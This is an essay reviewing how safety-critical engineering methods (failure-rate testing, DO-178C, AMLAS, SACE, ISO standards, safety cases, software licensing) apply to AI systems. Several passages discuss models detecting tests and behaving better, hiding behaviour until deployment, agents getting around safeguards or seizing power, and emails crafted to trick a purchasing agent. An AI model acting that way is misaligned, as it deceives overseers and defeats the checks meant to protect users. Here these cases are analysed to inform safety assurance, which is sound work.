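Running the program for 3,000 hours without a failure therefore shows that it fails no more than about once per 1,000 hours. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and they would need 3 billion hours without one to demonstrate that rate. The table gives the equivalent figures for the integrity levels.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Clean running time needed | Time with one copy running |
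|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 hours (start of SIL 1) | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| 1 per million hours (start of SIL 2) | 3 million hours | 340 years |
| 1 per 10 million hours (start of SIL 3) | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| 1 per 100 million hours (start of SIL 4) | 300 million hours | 34,000 years |
| 1 per billion hours (target for catastrophic aircraft failures) | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

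Engineers can save time by running many copies at once, but even 10,000 copies would take 34 years to reach the aircraft target. According to Ladkin, the software also has to stay exactly the same throughout, the test conditions have to match future use, and the testers have to notice every failure. If they find a fault and correct it, they have a new version and must start again. They also can't assume that slightly different conditions will produce only slightly different results, because a small change in input can make a program follow a completely different path.

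### Aviation's record

Supporters of standards often point to aviation, where developers have followed the software standard DO-178C and its predecessors. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) reports that the Airbus A320 family alone had made over 62 million flights by 2014. This record is strong evidence that the aviation industry can build very safe systems that depend on software.

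It is much weaker evidence for the standard itself. Graydon and Holloway point out that careful companies might both follow the standard diligently and build safe aircraft, without one causing the other. Several participants at their workshop thought that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards. Aircraft have also become safer for other reasons, such as better systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. A standard that worked well for older aircraft might work less well for more complex or autonomous software.

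This uncertainty matters to anyone who wants to copy aviation. If aviation's safety comes mostly from the activities listed in DO-178C, AI developers could gain a lot from adapting that document and from the standards that committees are now writing for AI components. If it comes mostly from experienced teams and from certifiers who can ground an aircraft, the document alone would achieve little. The uncertainty also matters within aviation, because engineers who don't know why a standard works may change something that seems unimportant and lose the protection it gave.

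### Confidence that software is free of faults

Rushby and colleagues try to explain how certifiers can reasonably approve an aircraft without billions of hours of testing. By the time certifiers examine aircraft software, they don't expect to find faults in it. Their checks instead give them confidence that it contains no fault that could cause a catastrophe. Let p be the probability that the software is free of such faults, in which case it will survive any number of flights. If it does have a fault, let q be the probability that it fails on any one flight. The probability that it survives n flights is then:

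p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

As the number of flights grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. If certifiers can justify a p of 0.99, the software has at least a 99% chance of running for the fleet's whole life without a catastrophic failure.

The certifiers also rely on experience to protect against the possibility that the software is faulty. Rushby and colleagues report that if p is above 0.9, the chance of surviving n flights stays well above p as long as the software has already completed more than n/10 flights without failure. About 1,000 test flights would then support a prediction for nearly 10,000 flights, enough for a small fleet's first months in service. Once the aircraft have completed those flights safely, the certifiers can make a prediction for nearly 100,000, and so on. It takes about five such steps to get from 1,000 flights to 100 million.

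The argument depends on p, and nobody has a well-founded value for it. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers to imagine 100 systems that all met a particular group of objectives, and to estimate how many might ever fail because of a related fault. Those estimates could be wrong. Researchers could instead count how many past systems have never failed, though some of those may contain faults that haven't shown up yet. DO-178C has 71 objectives for Level A, the most critical software, and 26 for the less critical Level D. The proposal assumes that meeting the additional objectives raises p, which is close to what critics of standards want someone to demonstrate.

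Ladkin describes how Littlewood and Rushby applied similar reasoning to systems with a backup. A complex program does the main job, and a much simpler one brings the system to a safe state if the complex one fails. Suppose an assessor estimates a 1 in 1,000 probability that the complex program fails, and the same probability that the simple one has any fault. The probability that both fail is then at most 1 in a million, unless they share a mistake such as a misunderstood requirement. The British nuclear industry doesn't let anyone claim a probability below 1 in 100,000 for such shared failures. Adding that minimum to the 1 in a million gives 1.1 in 100,000, so shared mistakes account for about nine-tenths of the estimated risk.

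### Benchmarks for AI safety

The formula is much less reassuring for general-purpose AI. Developers already know that their models make mistakes, so p is zero and the formula reduces to (1 − q)^n. A model that gives a dangerous answer in one of every million conversations, on average, has a 37% chance of completing a million conversations without giving one, and almost no chance of completing 10 million.

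AI safety has one advantage over DEF STAN 00-55, in that researchers routinely test the finished product. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method of scoring the answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170, or 81%, tested only known risks in predetermined ways. Another 33 searched for new examples of anticipated risks, and only two looked for completely unforeseen ones. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, which counts a mildly rude answer the same as a dangerous one. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they chose. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative, but moderate errors wouldn't change the overall pattern.

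Yu and colleagues also find that the link between a score and actual harm is weak. Halving a model's score for toxic language, for instance, doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users. To show what a score leaves out, they estimate what copyright violations might cost a medium-sized chatbot service in a year. GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the copyright tests on one benchmark. They multiply this by the share of users' requests that try to get around a model's rules (about 1%), the share of violations that lead to legal action (0.2%), 3.6 million requests a year and average damages of about $31,600. The result is somewhat over $10,000 a year. Only the failure rate comes from the benchmark, and the other four numbers are rough estimates from elsewhere.

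Yu and colleagues recommend borrowing from safety engineering, and cite integrity levels as an example of engineers turning acceptable risk into a target probability. Engineers can do that for hardware, but Ladkin explains that for software they have the levels and no accepted way to show that a program meets the corresponding rate. AI researchers who adopted the levels would still need to find a way to show this.

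### Checks by other researchers

Alignment research also appears to have few independent checks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. Nine discussed the limitations of their results in some detail, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie was the only person who coded it. By Navaie's calculation, finding none in ten is compatible with a true share of up to 28% of papers citing such checks, so they could be fairly uncommon rather than absent.

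Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for alignment research, which would require, for example, at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. The code aims to make claims auditable, so that other people can reconstruct and challenge them, rather than to certify that a system is safe. Navaie mentions the aviation target of one failure per billion hours only as an analogy, because alignment researchers have no comparable accident statistics, no complete list of failures and no system that stays the same for long. Auditability is a more realistic aim than certification, and raters applied the code fairly consistently in a trial on eight papers. But the code has the same gap in its evidence as the engineering standards, because nobody has yet shown that papers that follow it reach more reliable conclusions.

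### Single tries and repeated ones

A score from one attempt at each question can also make a model look more dependable than it is. Google researchers tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) with a benchmark of 544 simple questions, in groups of four closely related versions. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers gave each question to 18 models several times.

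The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They also solved every group of question versions when the researchers counted only each model's best attempts, so they had the ability. But the five averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every version in a group correctly on repeated tries. Across all 18 models, the gap between best attempts and consistent success ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points. Mistakes in interpreting images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text.

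Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. The questions also have little to do with dangerous behaviour. But the figures do show that a model can score well on single tries and still be inconsistent, which matters a great deal when a system repeats a task. A model with an independent 97% chance of completing each step correctly would get through 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time. Safety benchmarks that use each question only once could miss the same inconsistency.

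### What AI makes easier to test

Repeated trials are far quicker to run on an AI model than on a factory press or an aircraft. To show that a model gives a harmful answer in fewer than one in a million conversations, a developer needs about 3 million conversations with no harmful answer. If each conversation takes a minute and 10,000 copies of the model run at once, the test takes five hours.

Controlled comparisons are also easier with AI models. To test a software standard properly, researchers would have to pay several teams to build the same product, some with the standard and some without. An AI developer can train two copies of a model, change only one part of the training, and give both the same test. Kutasov and colleagues did something like this when they compared different kinds of ethical training at Anthropic. Researchers could also adapt McDermid's test by launching the same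 attacks on models with stricter and looser safeguards to see whether the stricter safeguards stop more.

But the conditions that Ladkin lists for ordinary software are still hard to meet. Developers update their models often, and each update is a new version. Millions of test conversations are informative only if they resemble real use, and attackers look for requests that the testers didn't think of. A model may also detect that it is being tested, as Needham and colleagues found, and behave better than it would in use.

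Somebody also has to notice every failure, but no team of people can read 3 million conversations, so researchers usually have another model grade them. Yu and colleagues did this for a small benchmark on teenagers' mental health, and the model's grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of the 30 answers they checked. A grader that differs from experts this often can't confirm a failure rate of one in a million.

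The most serious failures are the hardest to study in this way. Researchers can't let a model cause a catastrophe to measure how often it happens, so they use substitutes, such as fictional scenarios. Running more trials makes the substitute's results more precise, but it doesn't show how well those results predict the real event.

Cheap trials also don't help much with standards for whole organisations, such as rules on who may approve a release. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and they differ in their staff, products and customers. If the companies with stricter rules had fewer incidents, identifying the cause would be about as hard as it is in aviation.

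## Which knowledge from safety-critical engineering applies to AI

Researchers can't yet show that following a safety standard prevents accidents, but engineers know a great deal about finding and controlling hazards. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, refers to a "robust body of knowledge" on avoiding design mistakes in software without AI. The editor of an AI safety guide could save years of work by borrowing from that knowledge, provided the methods still work on machines that learn their behaviour from data.

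### The argument from transfer

The case for borrowing has three premises:

1. Safety engineering has methods that people can reuse on new kinds of system.
2. Those methods rest on assumptions about the systems.
3. AI systems meet the assumptions well enough.

If all three are true, the methods should work about as well for AI as they do for pumps and aircraft.

Fields as different as nuclear power and high-rise housing have adopted safety cases, which gives some support to the claim that the methods are reusable. According to Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry and the railways followed after disasters in the 1980s, and the managers of high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. But Habli and colleagues concede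 that industries adopted safety cases because the approach looked sensible, without conclusive evidence that it worked.

Most of the disagreement is about whether AI systems meet the assumptions, and the answer varies by system. A pedestrian detector is a learned component in a defined machine. It finds people in a car's camera images so that the car can brake. A general-purpose model acting as an agent is much less constrained. A small company might use one for purchasing, where it reads email, compares suppliers and pays invoices.

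### Five assumptions

Engineers normally assume that they can specify what a system should do before they build it. For example, a pump's programmer can write that the software must ignore a second signal from the same key. By contrast, developers train a pedestrian detector on examples because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a pedestrian. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) calls the difference between what people intend and what they state a "semantic gap". Engineers can still specify the result, such as how accurately the detector must locate a person.

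For the purchasing agent, even the result is hard to specify. If a regular supplier asks for early payment because it is short of cash, the company might want the agent to pay, refuse or ask the owner, depending on facts that nobody thought to list. The model's developer may not even know that anyone uses the model for purchasing.

Engineers also assume they can analyse a system part by part. In the car, they can set separate requirements for the camera, the detector and the brakes, and test each one. They can't divide the detector this way, because it has no separate part for recognising children that an engineer could inspect or replace. Retraining it to see better at night can also change how it performs by day. The purchasing agent has the same problem on a larger scale, because a single model reads the email, judges the supplier and decides what to pay. The company can at least keep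 the model separate from the software that moves the money.

A bounded setting makes analysis much easier. A carmaker can restrict automatic driving to motorways in dry weather and have a person drive in all other conditions. The purchasing agent's setting includes anyone who can email the company, and some of those people will write instructions to trick it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) says that ISO 21448, a standard on cars that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken, covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) accepts that a general-purpose model will often be used widely and for open-ended purposes.

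Past tests are a good guide only if the system and its surroundings stay much the same. A detector that has finished learning should give the same output for the same image, so the main worry is that its surroundings change, as when electric scooters become common. The agent's developer may replace the model every few months, and suppliers may change their behaviour once they learn how the agent responds. The ISO/IEC report warns that a system that keeps learning in use gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

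Finally, engineers assume that a system does not act differently because someone is testing it. A pedestrian detector may do better in a simulator than on a road because the images are simpler, which doesn't violate this assumption. But Needham and colleagues found that general-purpose models can often distinguish tests from real use. The ISO/IEC report lists five problems with verifying AI: the lack of a prior specification, behaviour that engineers can't separate into parts, limited test coverage, unpredictability, and drift over time. These cover much of what can go wrong with a pedestrian detector, but none of them concerns a system that recognises a test.

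### AMLAS, for a learned component

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a component that uses machine learning. It has six stages, and Hawkins and colleagues illustrate several of them with a pedestrian detector.

The engineers first work out what the whole car needs from the detector. They might require it to identify and correctly locate people on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. If the car also has a radar that can find people without machine learning, the engineers can set less strict requirements for the detector.

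In the second stage, they turn this into measurable requirements for the model. Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring it to locate a person to within 5 pixels and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in all expected lighting and any pose. They warn against relying on a single score, because some mistakes are worse than others. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is much more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph.

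Even a good measure may not translate directly into safety. Suppose a detector misses a person in 7% of single camera frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person five frames in a row would be about 1 in 600,000. But someone who is hard to detect in one frame because of a dark coat is usually hard to detect in the next, so misses tend to occur in a row. Engineers therefore have to test the moving car as well as the model.

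The third stage concerns data, which partly replace a specification. The engineers set requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Hawkins and colleagues describe a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure that doctors would use for both men and women, although 93.6% of its training data came from men. In another medical study, a model made 30% fewer errors after three eye specialists settled disputed labels through adjudication instead of a majority vote.

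The developers then train the model and check it on internal test data. In the fifth stage, they verify it on data that did not influence its training. In the sixth, they install it and test it as part of the whole system. Each stage ends with a written argument for why the evidence is good enough, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if any stage fails.

Borg and colleagues applied all of AMLAS to an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. They believed this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its creators. AMLAS requires 34 pieces of evidence, and the safety case was large even though they had kept the driving conditions very simple. They found that artificial images were a particularly poor source of examples without pedestrians. Their formula for choosing the best model also involved safety decisions, because it had to weigh missed people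 against needless braking, as any such formula must. Their work shows that an outside team can follow AMLAS and explain its reasoning, but it can't show whether the method would prevent injuries on a real road.

AMLAS focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before use. Hawkins and colleagues think parts of it could help with other kinds of machine learning. Its advice to begin with a hazard applies to a purchasing agent. Its advice on data is harder to follow, because the company can't see most of what the model learned from and nobody can define a complete sample of purchasing decisions.

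### SACE, for a whole autonomous system

A car can be dangerous even if its pedestrian detector works perfectly, for instance if it detects a child and swerves into traffic. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole machine and its decisions. York first issued SACE in 2022, and the current version, 1.1 (July 2026), mainly revises the final stage.

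| Stage | What engineers might do for a robot that delivers parcels in an office |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Describe the building, including glass doors that a laser sensor could miss |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Consider what happens if a person comes round a corner and the robot decides not to slow down |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Decide how the robot must behave, such as slowing down before every corner |
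| 4. Safety requirements | Set a maximum speed and a stopping distance |
| 5. Design | Choose sensors and brakes that can meet those requirements, and justify the choice |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Look for dangers that the design itself introduces, such as a brake that jams |
| 7. Operation out of context | Make sure the robot notices smoke in the corridor and stops somewhere safe |
| 8. Verification | Gather evidence that the finished robot meets its requirements |

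The seventh stage is a useful response to the problem of unbounded settings because it requires engineers to show that the robot can recognise when it has left the conditions they planned for, and that it then takes a low-risk action. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every situation on a city street, so they also ask engineers to justify their confidence that the list of scenarios is good enough.

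A purchasing agent's obvious safe response is to stop and ask a person. Recognising when to do so is much harder, because a fraudulent email can look exactly like an ordinary one. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), which adapts SACE for trains, describes it as suited to "complex but known" settings. SACE also leaves out the extra risks that arise when several autonomous systems work together, which matters when one company's purchasing agent negotiates with another company's sales agent.

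According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems methodologies*, regulators and government bodies use or recommend both AMLAS and SACE. The York-based Centre developed both methods, so this is evidence of outside interest more than of effectiveness.

### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues combine York's methods into a single structure, the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. The top level is an ethical argument about whether the benefits and risks are fairly shared, and whether any group bears a risk without receiving a benefit. The next level is an argument about the whole system, based on SACE. The bottom level contains arguments about the models, with AMLAS for models built for one purpose and a separate module for general-purpose ones.

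Habli and colleagues give the example of software that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors don't want it to recommend drugs that raise blood pressure when a patient's pressure is already high, so during training the developers penalise the model for doing this. A reviewer can follow the reasoning from the danger to the patient down to the training method.

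Starting from the whole system also reveals hazards that no test of the model would find. In intensive care, nurses are normally supposed to have a written prescription before giving an infusion. In an emergency, a doctor may tell them to start, and the doctor then writes the prescription afterwards. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first could follow the official procedure and still delay urgent treatment.

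The structure also lets engineers compensate for a model they can't fully trust. For example, they can add a monitor to a drone that blocks sudden large changes from the AI component that keeps the drone level. But such monitors need a reliable way to recognise a bad output. This is fairly easy for propeller speeds and difficult for an image classifier, because the drone has no independent way to check what the camera is looking at.

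The University of York's *The BIG Argument* presents the approach as suitable for general-purpose models too. Evidence that these models are safe comes mainly from capability evaluations, independent audits and red teaming. Habli and colleagues described the available templates as preliminary, and some address a model's ability to hide its behaviour until deployment. The BIG structure shows where the evidence fits in the safety case but does not make it stronger.

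### The ISO documents

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in functions that protect people, such as software that stops a factory press when a worker's hand gets too close. It describes the use of AI inside the protective function, in a machine that a conventional function protects, and as a tool for designing protective functions. It classifies AI technologies partly by how far existing safety standards apply to them. When engineers can't show compliance directly, they choose the properties the system needs and set acceptance criteria for each of three stages in its realisation. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information rather than requirements.

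ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends two existing car standards, ISO 26262 on malfunctions and ISO 21448 on systems that aren't good enough for their task. The committee decided that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for it to give detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. The document instead guides carmakers in arguing, for each project, that the risk is acceptably low, with evidence about the data, the model and the tests. Carmakers also have to collect data from cars on the road and periodically re-examine the argument.

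This is a big change from integrity levels, under which a developer could look up the recommended methods for SIL 2. It doesn't imply that a fixed list of methods makes an AI component safe, but it makes an assessor's job harder, because two assessors who agree that a test took place may disagree about whether an argument is convincing.

Both documents are still in their first edition, and committees are working on successors.

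| Document | Current edition | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | First edition, January 2024 | TS 22440, a technical specification in several parts |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024 | ISO 8800, a series of full International Standards |

The British standards body still lists the ISO/IEC report as current. Simkin (2021) recorded the plan to continue it as a technical specification. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project listing, describes the first part of TS 22440 as setting requirements for terminology, risk factors, methods and system designs. The comment period for a draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, closed in April 2026. ISO marked PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. It registered ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts,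 as a new project in October.

In an email titled *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), an engineer following the work on TS 22440, found it interesting that people were standardising safety and AI while still debating what AI is. An editor could cite both documents for now but would have to check the definitions again when the new series appears.

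### A short safety case

The company with the purchasing agent could write its own small safety case. The table includes a rebuttal, which is a reason the argument might fail.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent cannot send money to an account that staff have not approved. |
| Argument | The model has no access to the bank. It can only send requests to a small payment program, which rejects any account missing from an approved list. Only staff can edit the list. |
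| Evidence | A review of the payment program's code, tests with unapproved accounts, a record of who can edit the list, and attempts by testers to trick the agent with false invoices |
| Rebuttal | A fraudster could trick the agent into asking a clerk to approve a new account, and the agent writes persuasive messages. |
| Response | Before approving an account, the clerk phones the supplier on a number taken from the original contract. |

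The argument holds even if the model misunderstands an email or behaves differently under test, because the payment program enforces the limit. The company has moved the most important requirement from the model, which it can't analyse, to the payment program, which it can. This resembles the drone's monitor, and programmers have known how to build such restrictions for decades.

The claim is deliberately narrow. The agent could still overpay an approved supplier or reveal the company's prices to a competitor, and each hazard needs its own claim. A claim that the agent always acts in the company's interest would depend on evidence about the model itself, which is much harder to get. The rebuttal may also become stronger, because a more capable model could write more persuasive messages, so the company should reopen the case whenever the developer replaces the model.

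People who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that they are right. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the criticisms of the method. Asking someone else to write the rebuttals should help. Without such a challenge, a safety case can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues illustrate this danger with the review that followed the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

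### How AI developers use safety cases

*Safety Cases* (2024), an early proposal for general-purpose AI, ranked sixteen possible arguments by how practical they were, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. Arguments based on monitoring, test environments and reasoning that a model writes out in readable text did best overall, but none got full marks on all three measures.

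Leading developers have since brought safety cases into their safety policies, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Published examples are still few, and Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 is one of the closest to a safety case. Researchers have continued to work on the form of the arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), for example, distinguishes claims that a system is safe under certain constraints from claims that it is safe because its abilities are limited by design. It also describes comparative arguments, which are meant to show that a system is no worse than some baseline.

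AI developers' safety cases differ from those in older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that engineers traditionally maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. Habli and colleagues observe that work on frontier AI has mostly examined a model's dangerous capabilities, without considering any particular setting in which it would be used.

A developer doesn't need to describe each setting if the model lacks the dangerous ability altogether. A model that can't help anyone make a biological weapon won't do so in a hospital, a school or a laboratory. But in 2025, several developers could no longer rule out that their models could give this kind of help. Once a model may have the ability, the safety argument has to rest on safeguards. The setting then matters as much as it does for a pump, because whether the safeguards work depends on who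 uses the model, what else they can get access to, and who monitors them.

### The criticism from system safety

Following the system safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Dobbe (2025) argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so the field cannot establish it by studying a model alone. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* responds to the first full International AI Safety Report, which defined an AI system's safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs.

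Dobbe argues that reliability and safety are different. An organisation can use a very accurate facial recognition system to persecute people. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. A better benchmark score could therefore leave people no safer, and an unreliable model could be acceptable in a well-designed system.

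Dobbe also draws on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Because software has no physical limits, designers can keep adding features and patches until nobody understands what it should do. Dobbe considers large generative models an extreme case and regards "safe general-purpose AI" as a contradiction in terms. For many safety-critical jobs, Dobbe would use a simpler model or no AI at all.

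The point about reliability is convincing. In the purchasing agent example, the company gets more protection from its payment program than it would from a slightly more accurate model. Dobbe's conclusion about general-purpose AI is harder to apply. A hospital can choose a simpler system to control its pumps, but a developer whose model is already public has to decide what to do about people who might misuse it, and can't choose a narrow setting for them. The criticism is also less true of the field as a whole than of its technical research. Dobbe partly acknowledges this by noting that the report identifies a need for system safety approaches, though not in its executive summary or recommendations.

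### The objection from capable systems

Other critics, including Harding and Kirk-Giannini, think instead that engineering methods miss something, especially about autonomous agents. Unlike a factory press, a capable agent pursuing a badly chosen goal might find a way around a safeguard simply because it was in the way, and this could happen while every component was working correctly.

This objection has some weight because of the engineering documents' stated limits. AMLAS concentrates on labelled examples, ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, and SACE leaves out groups of cooperating systems. These limits are reasonable for a car or a delivery robot, but together they exclude much of what worries people about advanced agents.

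Habli and colleagues reply that a general-purpose model does not cause harm on its own. For a model to contribute to a biological attack, someone must intend to carry one out and have the necessary materials, so the analysis has to include society as well as the model. This answer is strong for misuse but less complete for an agent that acts for days without supervision. Even then, the harm depends on which accounts, tools and computers people have let the agent use. Engineers know how to analyse and restrict that access, but they know much less about what a system more capable than its overseers might do with the access it still has.

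Some people doubt that a written argument could ever be enough for such a system. A commenter on *Safety cases explained*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made a comparison with boarding an aircraft. The commenter would ideally want both a long record of test flights and an argument that the designers had thought of everything, but would trust the record over the abstract argument if the real flight was like the tests. That condition is hard to meet for a model that could seize power, because testers can't safely give it a real opportunity to do so.

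### What carries over

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues write in *The Safety of Autonomy* that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes" but that engineers must supplement them. This describes the pedestrian detector well, but some of the additions needed for general-purpose agents don't exist yet.

| Knowledge | Does it apply to AI? | What an editor would need to add |
|---|---|---|
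| Tracing each hazard to a control, independent review, and limits on access | Unchanged | Examples that involve AI |
| Treating users and organisations as part of the system | Unchanged | Cases where people rely too much on a model |
| Safety requirements | With adaptation | Measurable performance for detectors, and limits on actions for agents |
| Defining the setting of use | With adaptation | Ways to recognise when a system has left it |
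| Testing before release | With adaptation | Requirements for data, and new tests after each update |
| Safety cases | With adaptation | Written rebuttals, and a rule for when to reopen the case |
| Showing that a model behaves the same in tests and in use | Missing | An entry on an unsolved problem |
| Showing that the list of hazards is complete for open-ended use | Missing | An entry on an unsolved problem |
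| Predicting how groups of capable agents will behave together | Missing | An entry on an unsolved problem |

Learned components in defined machines therefore roughly meet the assumptions of safety-critical engineering, while general-purpose agents meet them only partly. A company can still use the methods unchanged to limit the damage an agent might do. The protection depends on how much access the company is willing to withhold, and an agent with very little access may not be worth paying for.

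## Licensing, certification and liability

Licensing and liability can make the consequences of ignoring a profession's advice more serious, and they can also make any mistake in that advice more damaging. If a guide says every safety case needs written rebuttals, an engineer can usually ignore it without consequence. If a state's licensing exam includes a question about rebuttals, everyone who wants the licence has to learn about them. And if an injured patient's lawyer can show a jury that the profession's own guide recommends rebuttals, an engineer who left them out will have to explain why.

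American software engineers argued over licensing for about 20 years, and the dispute split the two societies that had started the software engineering guide together.

### ACM and the Texas licensing board

In 1998, after five years of joint work on the profession, ACM and the IEEE Computer Society set up the permanent Software Engineering Coordinating Committee to oversee the guide and related projects. *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* (White and Simons, 2002) reports that the Texas licensing board for professional engineers then asked the two societies to help define criteria for its software exams.

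An advisory panel that ACM appointed in March 1999 asked the Texas board's representatives why they wanted to license software engineers, and they replied, "To assure the public safety." According to *Not Now, Not Like This* (2000), a column setting out ACM's position, the panel agreed that no licence could do this, because nobody knew how to test whether a person would write only safe programs. Programmers had no equivalent of the building code that structural engineers can check a design against when they sign off a building.

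The panel disagreed about what ACM should do. Some members thought states would license software engineers anyway, so ACM might as well help them do it properly. Some hoped licensing would help the field mature. The majority feared ACM's involvement would persuade the public that somebody knew how to guarantee safe software. In May 1999 ACM's governing Council sided with the majority and opposed licensing as premature and ineffective. ACM stopped helping with the Texas exam but stayed on the coordinating committee. The Council's motion also committed ACM to "developing a core body of knowledge".

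ACM therefore tried to help write the body of knowledge without supporting how Texas wanted to use it. This lasted about a year. The Council came to believe that helping Texas was becoming the committee's main purpose, and in June 2000 it called the committee's efforts toward licensing "misguided" and withdrew.

White and Simons explain that software engineers could be licensed only as Professional Engineers, which meant passing tests on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The Council also thought people would treat the licence as a promise that its holder could produce reliable software, and that the field knew too little to make such a promise. Kaner adds that ACM had assessed the guide itself and found it seriously flawed.

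Some Council members also suspected a dispute over professional jurisdiction. Canadian engineering bodies had sued Memorial University of Newfoundland for running a software engineering programme outside its engineering college. To these members, organisations that depended on licensing fees seemed to see programmers as a promising source of more fees.

### Knight and Leveson's task force

One of the task forces that reported to the Council before the withdrawal dealt with safety-critical software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson chaired it, and its members included a specialist in aircraft software, an executive from a maker of medical implants, an ethicist and Kaner. The task force met regulators, supporters of licensing and the head of the group that provides the exams. Knight and Leveson (2002), in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, report that it unanimously rejected the Professional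 Engineer licence for people who write safety-critical software.

A licensing exam needs a comprehensive, written body of knowledge, and the task force found none for safety-critical software. The IEEE guide couldn't fill the gap because it accepted only knowledge that applies to most projects. That excluded specialist knowledge that safety-critical systems need, such as how to build software that must respond within a fixed time. An exam based on the guide would test pump programmers mainly on what they share with web developers, even though the software in pumps and aircraft is the main reason for wanting a licence. Knight and Leveson also expected disputes over what to add, since researchers had scientifically evaluated relatively few of the techniques.

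Examiners typically took three years to update an exam, which seemed too slow for computing. An exam can avoid part of this problem by concentrating on lasting principles, as the guide's editors tried to do. Licences were harder to keep current because most states granted them for life and did not require further study. An engineer who graduated in 1970 and learned nothing afterwards could still be working on safety-critical software with a valid licence.

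The format of the exam was another difficulty. Candidates who lost marks on subjectively graded questions had brought legal challenges, so the examiners had switched entirely to multiple choice. Every question needed one demonstrably right answer and demonstrably wrong alternatives. An examiner could use such a question to ask a pump programmer what causes key bounce, but could hardly use one to ask whether a list of a pump's hazards is complete enough. A licence also required about four years of acceptable experience and recommendations from licensed engineers. These might reveal a candidate's judgement, but only if the candidate's supervisors and referees knew about safety-critical software.

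The most damaging finding was probably that nearly every state exempted engineers who worked for a company or the federal government. Consultants would need a licence, but very few people write safety-critical software alone and sell it directly to the public. The programmer of our infusion pump works for the manufacturer and would be exempt. If a state licensed AI work on the same terms, almost everyone who trains or tests a leading AI model today would be exempt too.

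Finally, the exam would test only minimal competence. Employers already could not find enough software engineers, and Knight and Leveson thought nobody would accept a test that kept many of them out of work. An easier test would exclude few people and have little effect on the quality of safety-critical software.

Most of these problems came from American licensing law and exam practice, which legislators and examiners could change. But changing the law would not produce the agreed body of knowledge that the field lacked. The task force suggested looking at other measures, such as government oversight, better education, pressure from insurers and independent inspection of the software itself.

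### Official practices in court

Malpractice is harm caused by falling below the standards of one's profession. According to Knight and Leveson, American courts at the time consistently rejected malpractice claims against software engineers because software engineering was not a licensed profession. Licensing would remove this obstacle, and engineers would then probably need malpractice insurance, which cost as much as $50,000 a year in some professions.

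Knight and Leveson also worried that courts and insurers could, over time, gain more influence over engineering practice than engineers had. If a jury found a practice negligent, insurers would probably advise engineers against it and might offer lower premiums to those who used recommended methods.

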